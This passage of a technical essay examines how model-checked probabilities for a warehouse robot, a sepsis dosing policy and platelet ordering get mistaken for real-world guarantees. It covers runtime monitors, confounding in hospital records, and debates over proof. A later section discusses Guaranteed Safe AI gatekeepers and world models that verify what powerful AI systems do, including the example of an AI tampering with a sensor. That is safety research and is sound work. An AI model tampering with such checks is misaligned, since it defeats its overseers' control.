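Combining evidence also goes wrong when the records lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) extend conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles. They find that data with too little detail about past failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor uses them conservatively. For example, a monthly count of failures can't show whether they came in clusters.

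Another way to combine evidence is to split a rare accident into more frequent parts and test each. If a robot crashes only when two sensors fail together, and each fails once in 1,000 runs, the crash probability is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. If just 1% of each sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as dust, the crash probability is more than ten times higher. Confirming a probability of one in a million directly would take 3 million runs. Butler and Finelli likewise object to assuming independence for backup software written by separate teams, because no feasible experiment can establish it at such low failure rates.

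### Monitoring in use

Validation uses past data, so the comparison with the model has to continue after deployment. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, starts from a safety proof about a model of a machine and its controller, and derives a condition that software can check at every control step. As long as the observed steps satisfy the condition, the model allows them and the proof applies to the actual run. The derivation is itself proved correct, so nobody has to trust a hand-written list of checks. Other monitors check a verification's assumptions separately, for instance that sensor noise stays within the assumed range and that the brakes slow the robot as strongly as assumed.

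A single step rarely proves a probabilistic model wrong, since an event with probability 0.01 should sometimes happen. The monitor has to accumulate evidence, and it can use the same kind of bets as Dejavu. To detect a doubling of the robot's chance of becoming close, it starts with a capital of 1, doubles it whenever a clear robot becomes close, and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 whenever a clear robot stays clear. It raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1,000. If the model is right, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. If the true probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02, the alarm comes after about half an hour.

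A doubled collision risk takes much longer to detect. If the risk in a close step rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the corresponding monitor needs about 870 close steps, or three shifts, to detect the change, and by then the robot has had about 35 collisions. Monitoring the cause is much faster. Each stop provides a stopping distance measurement, so monitoring can reveal worn brakes within a few dozen stops.

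When an alarm sounds, the robot should switch to a simpler, separately checked behaviour, such as driving at walking pace or stopping. It must switch early enough, because slowing down won't keep a robot at full speed from hitting a shelf ten centimetres away. Stopping may also be dangerous in an aisle with forklifts. The operator should withdraw the safety figure until the team has found the cause, repaired the model and checked the policy again, even if no accident followed the alarm.

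A monitor compares the model with sensor readings, so it can miss whatever the sensors miss. On the racing car, a monitor that used the same LiDAR could also have missed the shiny walls. A bumper switch or a second kind of sensor would help if it doesn't fail for the same reason. Changes in states that the robot rarely visits can go undetected for months. If the first sign of a missing transition is an accident, the monitor can't give a warning in time to prevent it.

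## A published number audited from start to finish

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best dose of fluids or vasopressors for a given patient, so researchers have tried to learn it from hospital records with reinforcement learning. In the sepsis study mentioned earlier, Gross trained a neural network to choose the doses and used COOL-MC to compute a 0.8751 probability that a patient survives under its policy. In the records used to build the model, 77% of patients survived. At face value, these figures mean the policy would have saved almost half of the patients who died.

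### A policy trained on the answer

Gross first had Storm analyse the full MDP with every dosing decision left open. Patients survive with probability 0.8751 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst. Storm also produced a policy that achieves the maximum, and the network learned to copy its choices. The network then chose doses for 25,000 simulated patients, and a filter called a shield replaced any dose that wasn't optimal in the model with one that was.

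The network matches the maximum because it learned from the optimal policy. That is fine for demonstrating COOL-MC, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds such a policy unaided. The model comes from *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), which trained five standard algorithms on it without this help. The resulting policies reached survival probabilities between 0.79 and 0.86.

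If the shield had stayed on during the check, any network would have scored 0.8751. It was probably off, because removing one of the network's inputs lowered the computed probability, and a shield would have corrected the resulting mistakes.

The calculation itself looks sound. Gross names the version of Storm but not the solver's method or tolerance. That omission can matter because the property has no step limit, and an iterative solver may then stop far from the true probability. Here, though, a run under the optimal policy lasts only about 11 steps, so stopping at the usual tolerance of $10^{-6}$ should leave an error of around 0.00001. Choudhary and colleagues also computed the optimum with their own software and got 0.88.

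The policy's induced chain has 717 states and 35,045 transitions. The full MDP has the same states and 112,821 transitions, only about three times as many. Gross assumes that all 25 treatments are available in every state, which should give far more transitions than that. The PRISM file probably lists only the treatments that were common in each state. If so, the best and worst values wouldn't change, for a reason explained below, but COOL-MC would have substituted another treatment whenever the network picked an unlisted one. The paper should report how often this happened.

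The network's inputs are a bigger problem for applying the result to patients. Each state stands for a group of similar patients, and the checker gave the network the group's average for each of 47 measurements. The 0.8751 covers only the doses the network chooses for these averages. A real patient's measurements differ from them, so the network may choose a different dose.

### A model made from hospital records

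ICU-Sepsis uses the records of about 17,000 patients treated in Boston intensive care units between 2001 and 2012. Most of the method for building it comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which presented an earlier dosing system called the AI Clinician.

Choudhary and colleagues cut each patient's stay into 4-hour blocks. Each block has 47 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and earlier doses, and clustering grouped similar blocks into states. Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels, including none, which makes 25 treatments. The transition probabilities come from counting what happened after each treatment in each state.

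Many of these counts are small. The patients spent about 226,000 blocks in intensive care, an average of fewer than 13 for each combination of state and treatment. Choudhary and colleagues therefore used a treatment's own counts in a state only if doctors had given it there more than 20 times. They dropped states in which no treatment was that common, which left 713 patient states. Three more states mark survival, death and the end of a run. Gross added a starting state, from which simulated patients enter the others in the same proportions as in the records.

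If doctors gave a treatment 20 times or fewer in a state, the model assigns it the average effect of the common treatments in that state. For example, if doctors almost never gave the maximum dose of vasopressors to patients with healthy blood pressure, because it would have been dangerous, then choosing that dose in the model has the same effect as picking one of the usual treatments at random. An average can't be better than the best common treatment or worse than the worst, so the rare treatments don't affect the 0.8751 or the 0.633. The 0.633 is therefore the worst a policy can do with routine treatments, and a reckless policy could do far more harm to real patients.

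Choudhary and colleagues chose this rule because they regard rare treatments as unavailable and didn't want to invent outcomes for them. The rule makes sense in a benchmark for comparing algorithms, but in a safety analysis it removes the harm that the analysis should find.

Even a treatment that passes the threshold may have little data behind it. If doctors gave it 21 times and no patient died in the next four hours, the model assigns it zero risk of death in that period, although the 95% upper confidence bound on the true risk is 0.13.

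### A lower threshold and other clusterings

The AI Clinician used a threshold of 5 instead of 20. In an appendix, Choudhary and colleagues rebuilt their model with that value and changed nothing else. The best possible survival probability rose from 0.88 to 0.96, and the average stay under the optimal policy rose from 11 to 24.8 steps. They suspect that the policy exploits rare treatments that happened to have good outcomes. To test this, they removed treatments at random and recomputed the policies' survival probabilities. The results varied more in the model with the lower threshold, as one would expect if its optimal policy depends on a few lucky cases.

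The higher threshold reduces this effect but is unlikely to remove it. The warehouse robot's luckiest braking pattern looked far safer than it was even after 200 tries, and here a treatment needs only 21 uses to pass the threshold. Choudhary and colleagues report no threshold above 20, so the paper doesn't show whether the optimum would keep falling at higher thresholds.

The clustering starts from random points, and different starting points produce different states. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions of the model from different starting points and found no significant differences in their properties, although they give no figures. This makes it unlikely that 0.88 is a fluke of one clustering. But all 30 versions use the same patients, 4-hour blocks and rule for rare treatments, so they would share any error these cause.

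Policies with similar survival probabilities can also recommend very different treatments. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues clustered sepsis records from the same database into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process with four other starting points. On average, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

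The AI Clinician and Gross's policy also seem to disagree, although both were built from the same database by nearly the same method. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the AI Clinician gives more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors did. Gross's policy gives no vasopressors in at least two thirds of the states, and in 35% of them it combines this with one of the two highest fluid doses. These are shares of states rather than patients, so the comparison is rough. Still, a doctor who consulted both policies would often get contradictory advice, even though each is optimal in its own model.

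### Agreement with the records

Choudhary and colleagues also estimated the doctors' own policy from the records and ran it in the model:

| | Survival | Average stay in 4-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 0.77 | 13.27 |
| Estimated doctors' policy, in the model | 0.78 | 9.22 |
| Random treatment, in the model | 0.78 | 9.45 |
| Optimal policy, in the model | 0.88 | 10.99 |

The close match between 0.77 and 0.78 is weak evidence for the model. If a model uses all the raw counts and is run with the doctors' estimated policy, arrivals and departures in each state balance exactly as they do in the records. The model must then reproduce the average survival and length of stay, even if it describes individual patients badly.

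For example, suppose 50 patients in a state called "ill" recover after one step and another 50 die after nine. Together they spend 500 steps in the state and leave it 100 times, so in the model a patient leaves with probability 0.2 at each step, and half of those who leave die. The average stay is five steps and half the patients die, as in the records. But a patient who is still ill after the first step has an even chance of survival in the model, while in the records every such patient died.

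Komorowski and colleagues defended the AI Clinician with a check of this kind. They simulated 2.5 million patients and found a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and an average stay of 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. They call these results very accurate. But they don't mention using separate records for the comparison, and if they used the records that supplied the counts, a close match was almost guaranteed.

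ICU-Sepsis fails even this easy test on the length of stay. Its simulated patients recover or die after about 37 hours on average, compared with 53 hours for the real patients. Raw counts would have given the right average, so later processing must have changed it. The threshold explains little of the gap, because lowering it to 5 raises the doctors' average only to 9.8 steps. Choudhary and colleagues describe the lengths as roughly in line with the data and don't investigate further. They also didn't test any policy on held-out patients, because in a benchmark the model counts as the truth.

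The random policy's 0.78 is harder to interpret. Choudhary and colleagues point out that this policy can only choose among treatments that doctors commonly used, so it never does anything unreasonable. But in the model, the choice among these treatments can move survival from 0.633 to 0.875. If the real effect were that large, trained doctors should do better than random choice. Their judgement about doses may be worthless, but more plausibly, much of the apparent range comes from chance and from differences between patients that are missing from the model.

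A recent randomised trial, ARISE FLUIDS, gives some outside evidence. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, to receive more fluid, or less fluid with earlier vasopressors. The earlier-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid in the first 24 hours. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 2.7 days.

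The trial compared two general strategies, so it can't rule out that doses tailored to each patient would help. It also covered sicker patients than ICU-Sepsis does. But a large change in dosing made no measurable difference, so a claim that dosing alone would raise survival by ten percentage points needs strong evidence.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors give higher doses to patients who look worse, and those patients die more often whatever the dose. If the model's states don't fully record how ill someone is, its counts make the treatment look responsible for deaths that the illness caused, a problem called confounding.

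Suppose half the patients in one state are severely ill in a way that none of the 47 measurements captures. A high dose lowers their risk of death from 0.40 to 0.30, and it lowers the other patients' risk from 0.10 to 0.05. Doctors can see who is worse, so they give the high dose to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others. The counts then show these death rates:

$$\text{high dose: } 0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.25, \qquad \text{low dose: } 0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.16.$$

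The high dose helps everyone but looks harmful in the records, where the death rate is 0.25 with the high dose and 0.16 with the low dose. A policy based on those counts gives everyone the low dose, and the checker reports a death rate of 0.16. The real rate would be 0.25, compared with 0.175 if everyone got the high dose. More records would make the misleading estimates more precise, and the confidence intervals around them would eventually exclude the true rates.

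Gottesman and colleagues saw signs of this in real data. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried for them.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag generated patients with a sepsis simulator, so the true model was known. They hid glucose level and diabetes status from the learning program, which estimated a model from counts and learned a policy. The evaluation was optimistic, but the policy did poorly when Oberst and Sontag ran it in the full simulator.

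Gross's policy chooses no fluids and no vasopressors in 32.4% of states. That could be good advice for recovering patients or the mistake that Gottesman and colleagues describe. Gross doesn't report how ill the patients in those states are. This would be easy to check with COOL-MC, which can label the states with severe organ failure and compute how often the policy withholds treatment there.

The most useful finding in Gross's study is that the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours was the network's most important input in 93.4% of the states. Removing it also lowered the survival probability more than removing any other input. Gross suspects that the network largely continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. But the network only had to tell 713 fixed sets of averages apart, so a less worrying explanation may be that the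 previous dose was a convenient way to do it.

Either way, the habit is risky outside the model. In the records, a doctor chose the previous dose, so it carries information about what the doctor could see, including things nobody entered in the database. Once the policy chooses the doses, the previous one shows only what the policy did four hours earlier, and the network would be relying on information that the dose no longer carries.

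### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician attracted wide attention and sharp criticism. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of its 500 test runs, a policy of never giving any drugs scored higher than the doctors. They also objected to the 4-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover on vasopressors within a single block. The data may then show a patient with normal pressure who received vasopressors, and the program could learn to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal.

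Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician with 1-hour blocks and 5,366 patients. For one patient, it recommended no treatment through hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They also pointed out that the original AI Clinician's results differed between its two data sets. In the Boston records, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than it recommended. In records from other hospitals, a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres seemed to make no difference to mortality.

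Komorowski and colleagues replied that the 1-hour version used different patients and a different model, so its behaviour is weak evidence about theirs, and that nobody should judge a system by one hand-picked patient. They attributed the no-drug result to the scoring method, importance sampling, which reweights old records as the Dejavu deployment test does. It scores a no-drug policy only on untreated patients, who were the healthiest. They agreed that 4 hours is quite coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

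The reply about the no-drug policy is convincing. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found the same effect a year earlier. It doesn't affect the 0.8751 directly, because Gross didn't use importance sampling. The objection to the 4-hour blocks does apply, since ICU-Sepsis uses them too.

Importance sampling gives widely varying estimates because the records contain so few patients whom doctors treated as the policy would have. Gottesman and colleagues set aside 3,855 patients to test a learned policy, and on average only 25 of them had received exactly the recommended treatments throughout. These patients also had unusually short stays. Model checking gives the exact probabilities that Gross presents as an advantage, but it does so by using the model to fill in what would have happened to the other patients.

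Gottesman and colleagues also tried filling the gap with a model, but its estimate was far too optimistic. Their scale rewards survival and gives less weight to later outcomes. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, while the doctors scored about 30 and zero mortality with stays of the usual length would score about 50.

Hospital tests have begun only for the AI Clinician. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study at two British hospital trusts that compares the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions, without showing the recommendations to the doctors on duty. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* announces a follow-up with the system running at the bedside in four intensive care units. The follow-up is planned to include 64 participants, counting patients and doctors, and is meant to prepare for a large randomised trial. The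 copy of its registry record in *AI Clinician XP2* dates from February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a separate experiment in which doctors prescribed for 24 patient scenarios drawn from old records. The experiment can show whether the advice changes what doctors prescribe, but not whether patients do better. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. None of these sources reports that any patient lived longer because of the AI Clinician, and Gross's policy hasn't been used to treat patients.

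Choudhary and colleagues warn that their model should not guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning for the new results. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

### A verdict on each condition

The model's outcome is 90-day survival, which matters more to patients than blood pressure or any other short-term measure. But the property leaves out complications. In ARISE FLUIDS, 5.0% of the patients who received more fluid developed fluid in the lungs, compared with 0.6% of the others. Gross's policy gives 54% of its simulated patients the maximum dose of fluid without vasopressors at some point. Choudhary and colleagues also warn that a policy based only on the current state may change the vasopressor dose abruptly, which can disturb the heart's rhythm.

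| Condition | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation is accurate | A separate calculation gives 0.88, and runs are short | Met |
| The deployed policy is the one analysed | The network saw group averages, never individual patients | Unsupported for real patients |
| The states keep every distinction that matters | 4-hour blocks hide rapid changes, and learned treatments depend heavily on the clustering | Probably not met |
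| The transition probabilities are right | Stays are 31% too short, confounding is likely, and there was no held-out test | Not met |
| Nothing is missing | The model leaves out the effects of rare treatments and some patient states | Not met |
| The start and duration match | Patients enter as they did in Boston in 2001–2012, and the outcome is 90-day survival | Met only for a similar mix of patients |
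| The property captures the harm | It counts deaths but no complications | Partly met |

A corrected statement of the result would be: "ICU-Sepsis is a simplified model estimated from the records of about 17,000 patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. In this model, the trained policy leads to 90-day survival with probability 0.8751, the highest any policy can reach. How many real patients would survive under the policy is unknown."

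## How the number gets mistaken for a real-world guarantee, and how to state it

The corrected statement about the sepsis policy takes three sentences, whereas "0.8751" fits into a headline. People who pass a result on tend to keep the number and shorten the rest. The warehouse robot's 0.0194 might travel like this:

| Document | Wording | What the writer dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | In the three-state model, the sampled policy collides within 100 steps of a clear start with probability 0.0194 | |
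| Abstract | The trained policy has a 1.9% collision probability within 100 steps | The model, the starting state |
| Press release | Mathematicians prove that the robot is 98% collision-free | The number of steps |
| Safety file | Collision risk below 2%, formally verified | The version of the policy |
| Tender | The supplier guarantees a collision rate below 2% | Any sign that the number came from a calculation |

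The number can be misread even if nobody in this chain lies. A manager who reads the tender will probably assume it applies to a shift or a month of driving, but even in the model, the robot is almost certain to collide during a shift.

### Platelets in the abstract and in the model

Platelets keep for only about five days, so a blood bank must order often without knowing future demand. Gross (2026) trained a neural network to choose the daily order and analysed it with COOL-MC. According to the abstract, "the trained policy achieves a 2.9% stockout probability" within 200 steps. The paper later uses the phrase "PCTL-verified safety guarantees".

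Gross also states that the demand figures come from a single Dutch region, that a policy verified with them may not suit other hospitals, and that the model cuts off the highest demands. The abstract also names the model. Someone who reads the whole paper can work out most of the conditions behind the 2.9%, but a hospital buyer who sees only that figure can't.

In the model, each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps are 100 days. If the risk stays roughly constant, 2.9% over 100 days is about 10% over a year.

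"Stockout" also refers only to a state with no platelets in stock. The model subtracts the day's demand and adds the next morning's delivery in a single step. Suppose the bank has 5 units on a Wednesday, hospitals need 9, and 14 more arrive on Thursday morning. Patients go short by 4 units, but the modelled stock goes from 5 to 14 and the checker counts no stockout. The 2.9% is therefore the chance of an empty shelf in the morning, and the chance that some patient goes without platelets could be considerably higher. The network was trained with a penalty for unmet demand, but the checker did not measure unmet demand.

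In the original COOL-MC paper, Gross and colleagues describe an expert who has to train a policy "with formal guarantees", and explain that these hold on a formal model the expert writes. The network can learn in one environment while the checker uses another, and the tool assumes no formal relation between the two. Unless the user makes sure they match, the guarantee may not even cover the simulator in which the network was trained.

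### Four common misreadings

Reporting too many decimals is the easiest error to spot. For the platelet model, Storm also computed the lowest stockout probability that any policy can reach, $3.14 \times 10^{-10}$ in 100 days. Taken literally, that is one stockout in about 870 million years. But the model assumes that demand follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 8 units on Wednesdays, and rules out any demand above 20. Under the full Poisson distribution, demand exceeds 20 on a given Wednesday with probability 0.000094, and at least once in 14 weeks with probability about 0.0013, which is four million times the computed stockout probability.

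Most of those Wednesdays wouldn't empty a well-stocked bank. But real demand can also jump after a train crash, and a Poisson distribution fitted to ordinary weeks gives such jumps very little probability. The figure is best read as "practically never, in this model". A useful rule is to drop every digit that would change if the modeller made another defensible choice. The sepsis result would then lose three of its four decimal places, because a lower threshold for rare treatments moved the best possible survival from 0.88 to 0.96.

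People can also mistake a model's probability for a success rate in the field. The best documented example is the handover robot, which had a computed success probability of 0.9999948 but succeeded in 88 of 100 real attempts, as its own team reported. Published cases of a buyer relying on such a number are hard to find, perhaps because purchasing files are rarely public. Gross suggests that blood bank managers could use COOL-MC to verify safety requirements before they deploy a new ordering policy. That would make sense if the model predicted the bank's own stock records well, but the platelet study doesn't compare its model with any such records.

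Results also don't carry over to a new site or a retrained policy. The racing car's verified controllers crashed much more often when the same hallway's shiny surfaces were uncovered. Retraining can change the outcome too. Two of the car's networks had the same size and training algorithm, but in the uncovered hallway one had 0 safe runs out of 10 and the other had 8. The remedy is to rerun the checker, as Gross and colleagues did for taxis with different fuel tanks, recomputing each policy's chance of running out of fuel for every tank size.

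Readers may also mistake an approximation for a bound. PRISM and Storm once returned 0.7248 for a probability of 0.75, so the result was too low to serve as an upper limit. Similarly, the cut-off in the platelet model removes the highest demands, which probably makes shortages look slightly rarer. Gross acknowledges this distortion but doesn't calculate how much it changes the 2.9%. The effect may be tiny, but the 2.9% isn't an upper limit for a bank whose demand follows the full Poisson distribution.

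### Smith, Fetzer and the limits of proof

The worry that proofs concern models and not machines is much older than learned policies. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack, but its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that proving the program correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof compares the program with its designers' model of the world, which did not include the moon rising.

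Smith doesn't blame the designers for leaving things out, because a model that left nothing out would be useless. But a machine acts in the whole world, including the parts its model ignores. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by their metal, so a cyclist may be kept waiting at a red light because a bicycle contains too little. Logicians have an exact theory of how a program relates to a model, but Smith saw no theory of how a model relates to the world. Statistical validation now partly addresses this, but it would have revealed the moonrise problem only if somebody had tested the radar on a suitable night.

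In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer attacked program verification in "Program Verification: The Very Idea". In a 1989 letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight others accused him of attacking a parody. They said that verification researchers did not promise an absolute guarantee about programs running on real hardware, and that many technical papers stated the limits carefully. They also objected that his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science.

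Fetzer replied that prominent computer scientists such as Tony Hoare had promised certainty. He himself held that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from relative verification, which can apply to physical machines but is never conclusive. In those terms, the verification of the 0.0194 is absolute for the Markov chain, but verification of any claim about the robot is relative.

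The two sides disagreed more about what researchers had claimed for proofs than about what a proof establishes. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

The strongest reply to Fetzer is that formally verified software has worked in real vehicles. In HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers installed it in several, including a helicopter with a crew. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) reports that the verified parts withstood sustained attacks by a test team. Proofs about software work this well partly because manufacturers build chips to match the model of a chip that the proofs use. Nobody designs floors or trains forklift drivers to match an MDP, so a collision probability needs far more evidence about its model than a proof about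 software does.

HACMS also shows how a result can be overstated when it is reported. The news article *British DARPA to build AI gatekeepers for quantitative safety guarantees* says the project "created an unhackable quadcopter" and proved that formal verification can produce bug-free software. The quadcopter withstood a test team's attacks, which is impressive but doesn't show that it is unhackable.

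### Guaranteed Safe AI

The same dispute now concerns much more powerful systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show a quantitative safety guarantee. Such a guarantee needs a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in the world model. For the warehouse robot, these are the MDP, the PCTL property and the model checker.

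The definition explicitly makes the guarantee relative to the world model. It also requires the model to cover every relevant effect and to err on the side of caution where feasible, so the developer is responsible for meeting the fifth condition.

"Guarantee" here covers proofs and sound upper bounds, but also estimates of an upper bound that approach the correct value with more computation. Such an estimate can still be wrong when the computation stops, as when ordinary value iteration stops too early. A report that uses the word should therefore specify which kind applies.

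Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator, and level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited. At level 4, someone has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The paper places hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems too generous, since the handover robot's model was also hand-written and its prediction was far off.

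Critics think the world model is the weak part. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal faults but proved nothing about the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Dickson argues that for threats such as engineered viruses, a precise model would have to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a perfect proof, a buyer would still have to check the second condition, that the machine being bought is the one in the proof.

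One commenter objected that Dickson had criticised a version that was too easy to refute. The proposals include narrower aims, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body.

The defenders' best answer is to narrow the claim. In the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender points out that engineers can prove a bridge will withstand a given earthquake without modelling the climate. Likewise, a proof that an AI never tampers with a certain sensor may need only a small model. A critic there replies that conventional tools can already handle cases like these, so the new approach matters only if a feasible world model can check important claims that those tools can't. The defender suggests a model of the human body that could show whether a new drug is toxic. Neither of them can point to such a model, so they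 disagree about what researchers will manage to build.

The verifier can instead be cautious, but if the world model can't distinguish safe code from code with a hidden security hole, a cautious verifier has to reject all code. The camera-guided plane had the same problem on a smaller scale, because its error limit for unknown lighting was too high to be useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to express its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, and the AI provably meets the specification in the model, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

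$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The formula is correct, but somebody has to supply $\varepsilon$. For 99% over 100 steps, $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.0001. By the 3/n rule, engineers need to observe about 30,000 steps in which nothing happens that the model rules out to show that $\varepsilon$ is this small. For 99% over an eight-hour shift, $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.00000035, and they likewise need about 300 such shifts. An AI that acts in the open world will also change the conditions under which the engineers collected the data.

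The paper argues that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over an informal argument. But different approaches don't necessarily rest on equally strong assumptions. Trials on the real machine, for instance, can be run without a list of what can happen.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing some of these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme originally led by David Dalrymple. In early 2024, the plan was to show that AI can work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. An early version of the programme thesis also widened the scope from sound bounds to include estimates that are correct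 only in the limit.

The plan has changed since then. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency dropped a planned £18 million award for building specialised AI models because general ones improved faster than expected. Nora Ammann, the current director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now begins with cybersecurity. ARIA's current call for proposals is for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each verified system.

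This is a sensible place to start, because computers behave much as their models predict and an attack gives quick feedback. It also postpones the hardest part of the original debate, since Ammann still wants to reach power grids, transport and medical devices, where the environment model has to describe people and weather.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore supports tools for auditing assumptions and for checking during operation whether observations still fit the environment model. Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with models. AI can also help write a model, but estimating how often forklifts appear in a particular aisle still requires data from that aisle.

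### Uses that need no validation

A number from an untested model can still support some decisions, such as the choice between two policies. In the warehouse model, the robot that always brakes when close has a collision probability of 0.0098, compared with 0.0194 for the one that accelerates 2% of the time. Both figures could be badly wrong, but the ranking is much easier to defend, because it holds as long as accelerating near an obstacle is riskier than braking and the two policies otherwise lead to the same situations.

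The platelet study offers a similar comparison. The trained policy runs out of stock with probability 0.029, while the best policy in the same model almost never does. Training clearly left a lot of avoidable risk, at least in the model, so the developers have good reason to continue it. Small differences deserve less trust. When Gross replaced all orders of 14 units with orders of 6, the stockout probability fell from 0.029 to 0.0287, and a blood bank can't tell from that change which policy is safer.

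A checker can also find failures. Gross and colleagues analysed a network that has to cross a slippery frozen lake, and found that it falls into the water at only one position, after choosing "left". With a physical robot, engineers could stage such a situation on the real machine. The test would reveal either a real failure, found with little effort, or a situation where the model differs from the machine.

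The strongest use of a model-checked probability is to refute a safety claim. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its robot is safe and offers an environment model as evidence, but the checker finds a collision probability of 0.2 in that model. Either the robot is dangerous or the model is wrong, and the argument fails in both cases. A low probability is less conclusive, because the model may omit the danger.

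The makers have to accept the model as realistic, and the number has to be the probability for the policy itself, not an upper bound from a conservative abstraction or the worst case over all available actions.

### A template for reporting

A report should let a stranger repeat the calculation and see what would make the result invalid. Here is one for the robot, with the invented data from earlier:

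| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 0.02 (computed: 0.0194) for a collision within 100 steps of one second |
| Start | Clear of obstacles. If close: 0.04 |
| Longer use | 0.997 for an eight-hour shift |
| Policy | Hash of the weights file; actions sampled at temperature 1; no exploration, no memory |
| Calculation | Name and version of the checker; 100 rounds; negligible numerical error |
| States | Clear, close, collision. "Close" covers 0.1 to 2 metres; effect of this grouping unknown |
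| Source of the probabilities | 200 approaches in 20,000 clear steps; 4 collisions in 200 close steps |
| Range from limited data | 0.004 to 0.062, with 95% confidence |
| Allowance for missing events | None seen in 20,000 steps; raises the upper limit to 0.076, with 90% confidence overall |
| Validation | No test on separate data yet |
| Conditions of use | This warehouse, dry floor, day shift, loads up to 20 kilograms |
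| Expires | After retraining, a software change, a new layout or a monitor alarm |

The upper limit of 0.076 combines the 0.062 with a chance of 0.00015 per step that something unlisted causes a collision. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both are right is at least 90%. This assumes that the logged steps are independent and typical of later use, and that grouping all the distances as "close" does not invalidate the limits.

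For a reader with little time, the table can be shortened to three sentences: "In a three-state model of the warehouse, the robot has about a 2% chance of a collision in 100 seconds. The data behind the model are compatible with anything from 0.4% to 7.6%. Nobody has yet tested the model on separate data." An operator whose limit is 3% can see that the robot might meet it, but that the evidence doesn't show that it does.

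### The number in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Dalrymple and colleagues call for such cases with quantitative guarantees, and allow the evidence to be theoretical, empirical or both. Suppose the robot's case has to support the claim that the chance of a collision within 100 steps is below 0.03. The argument could run:

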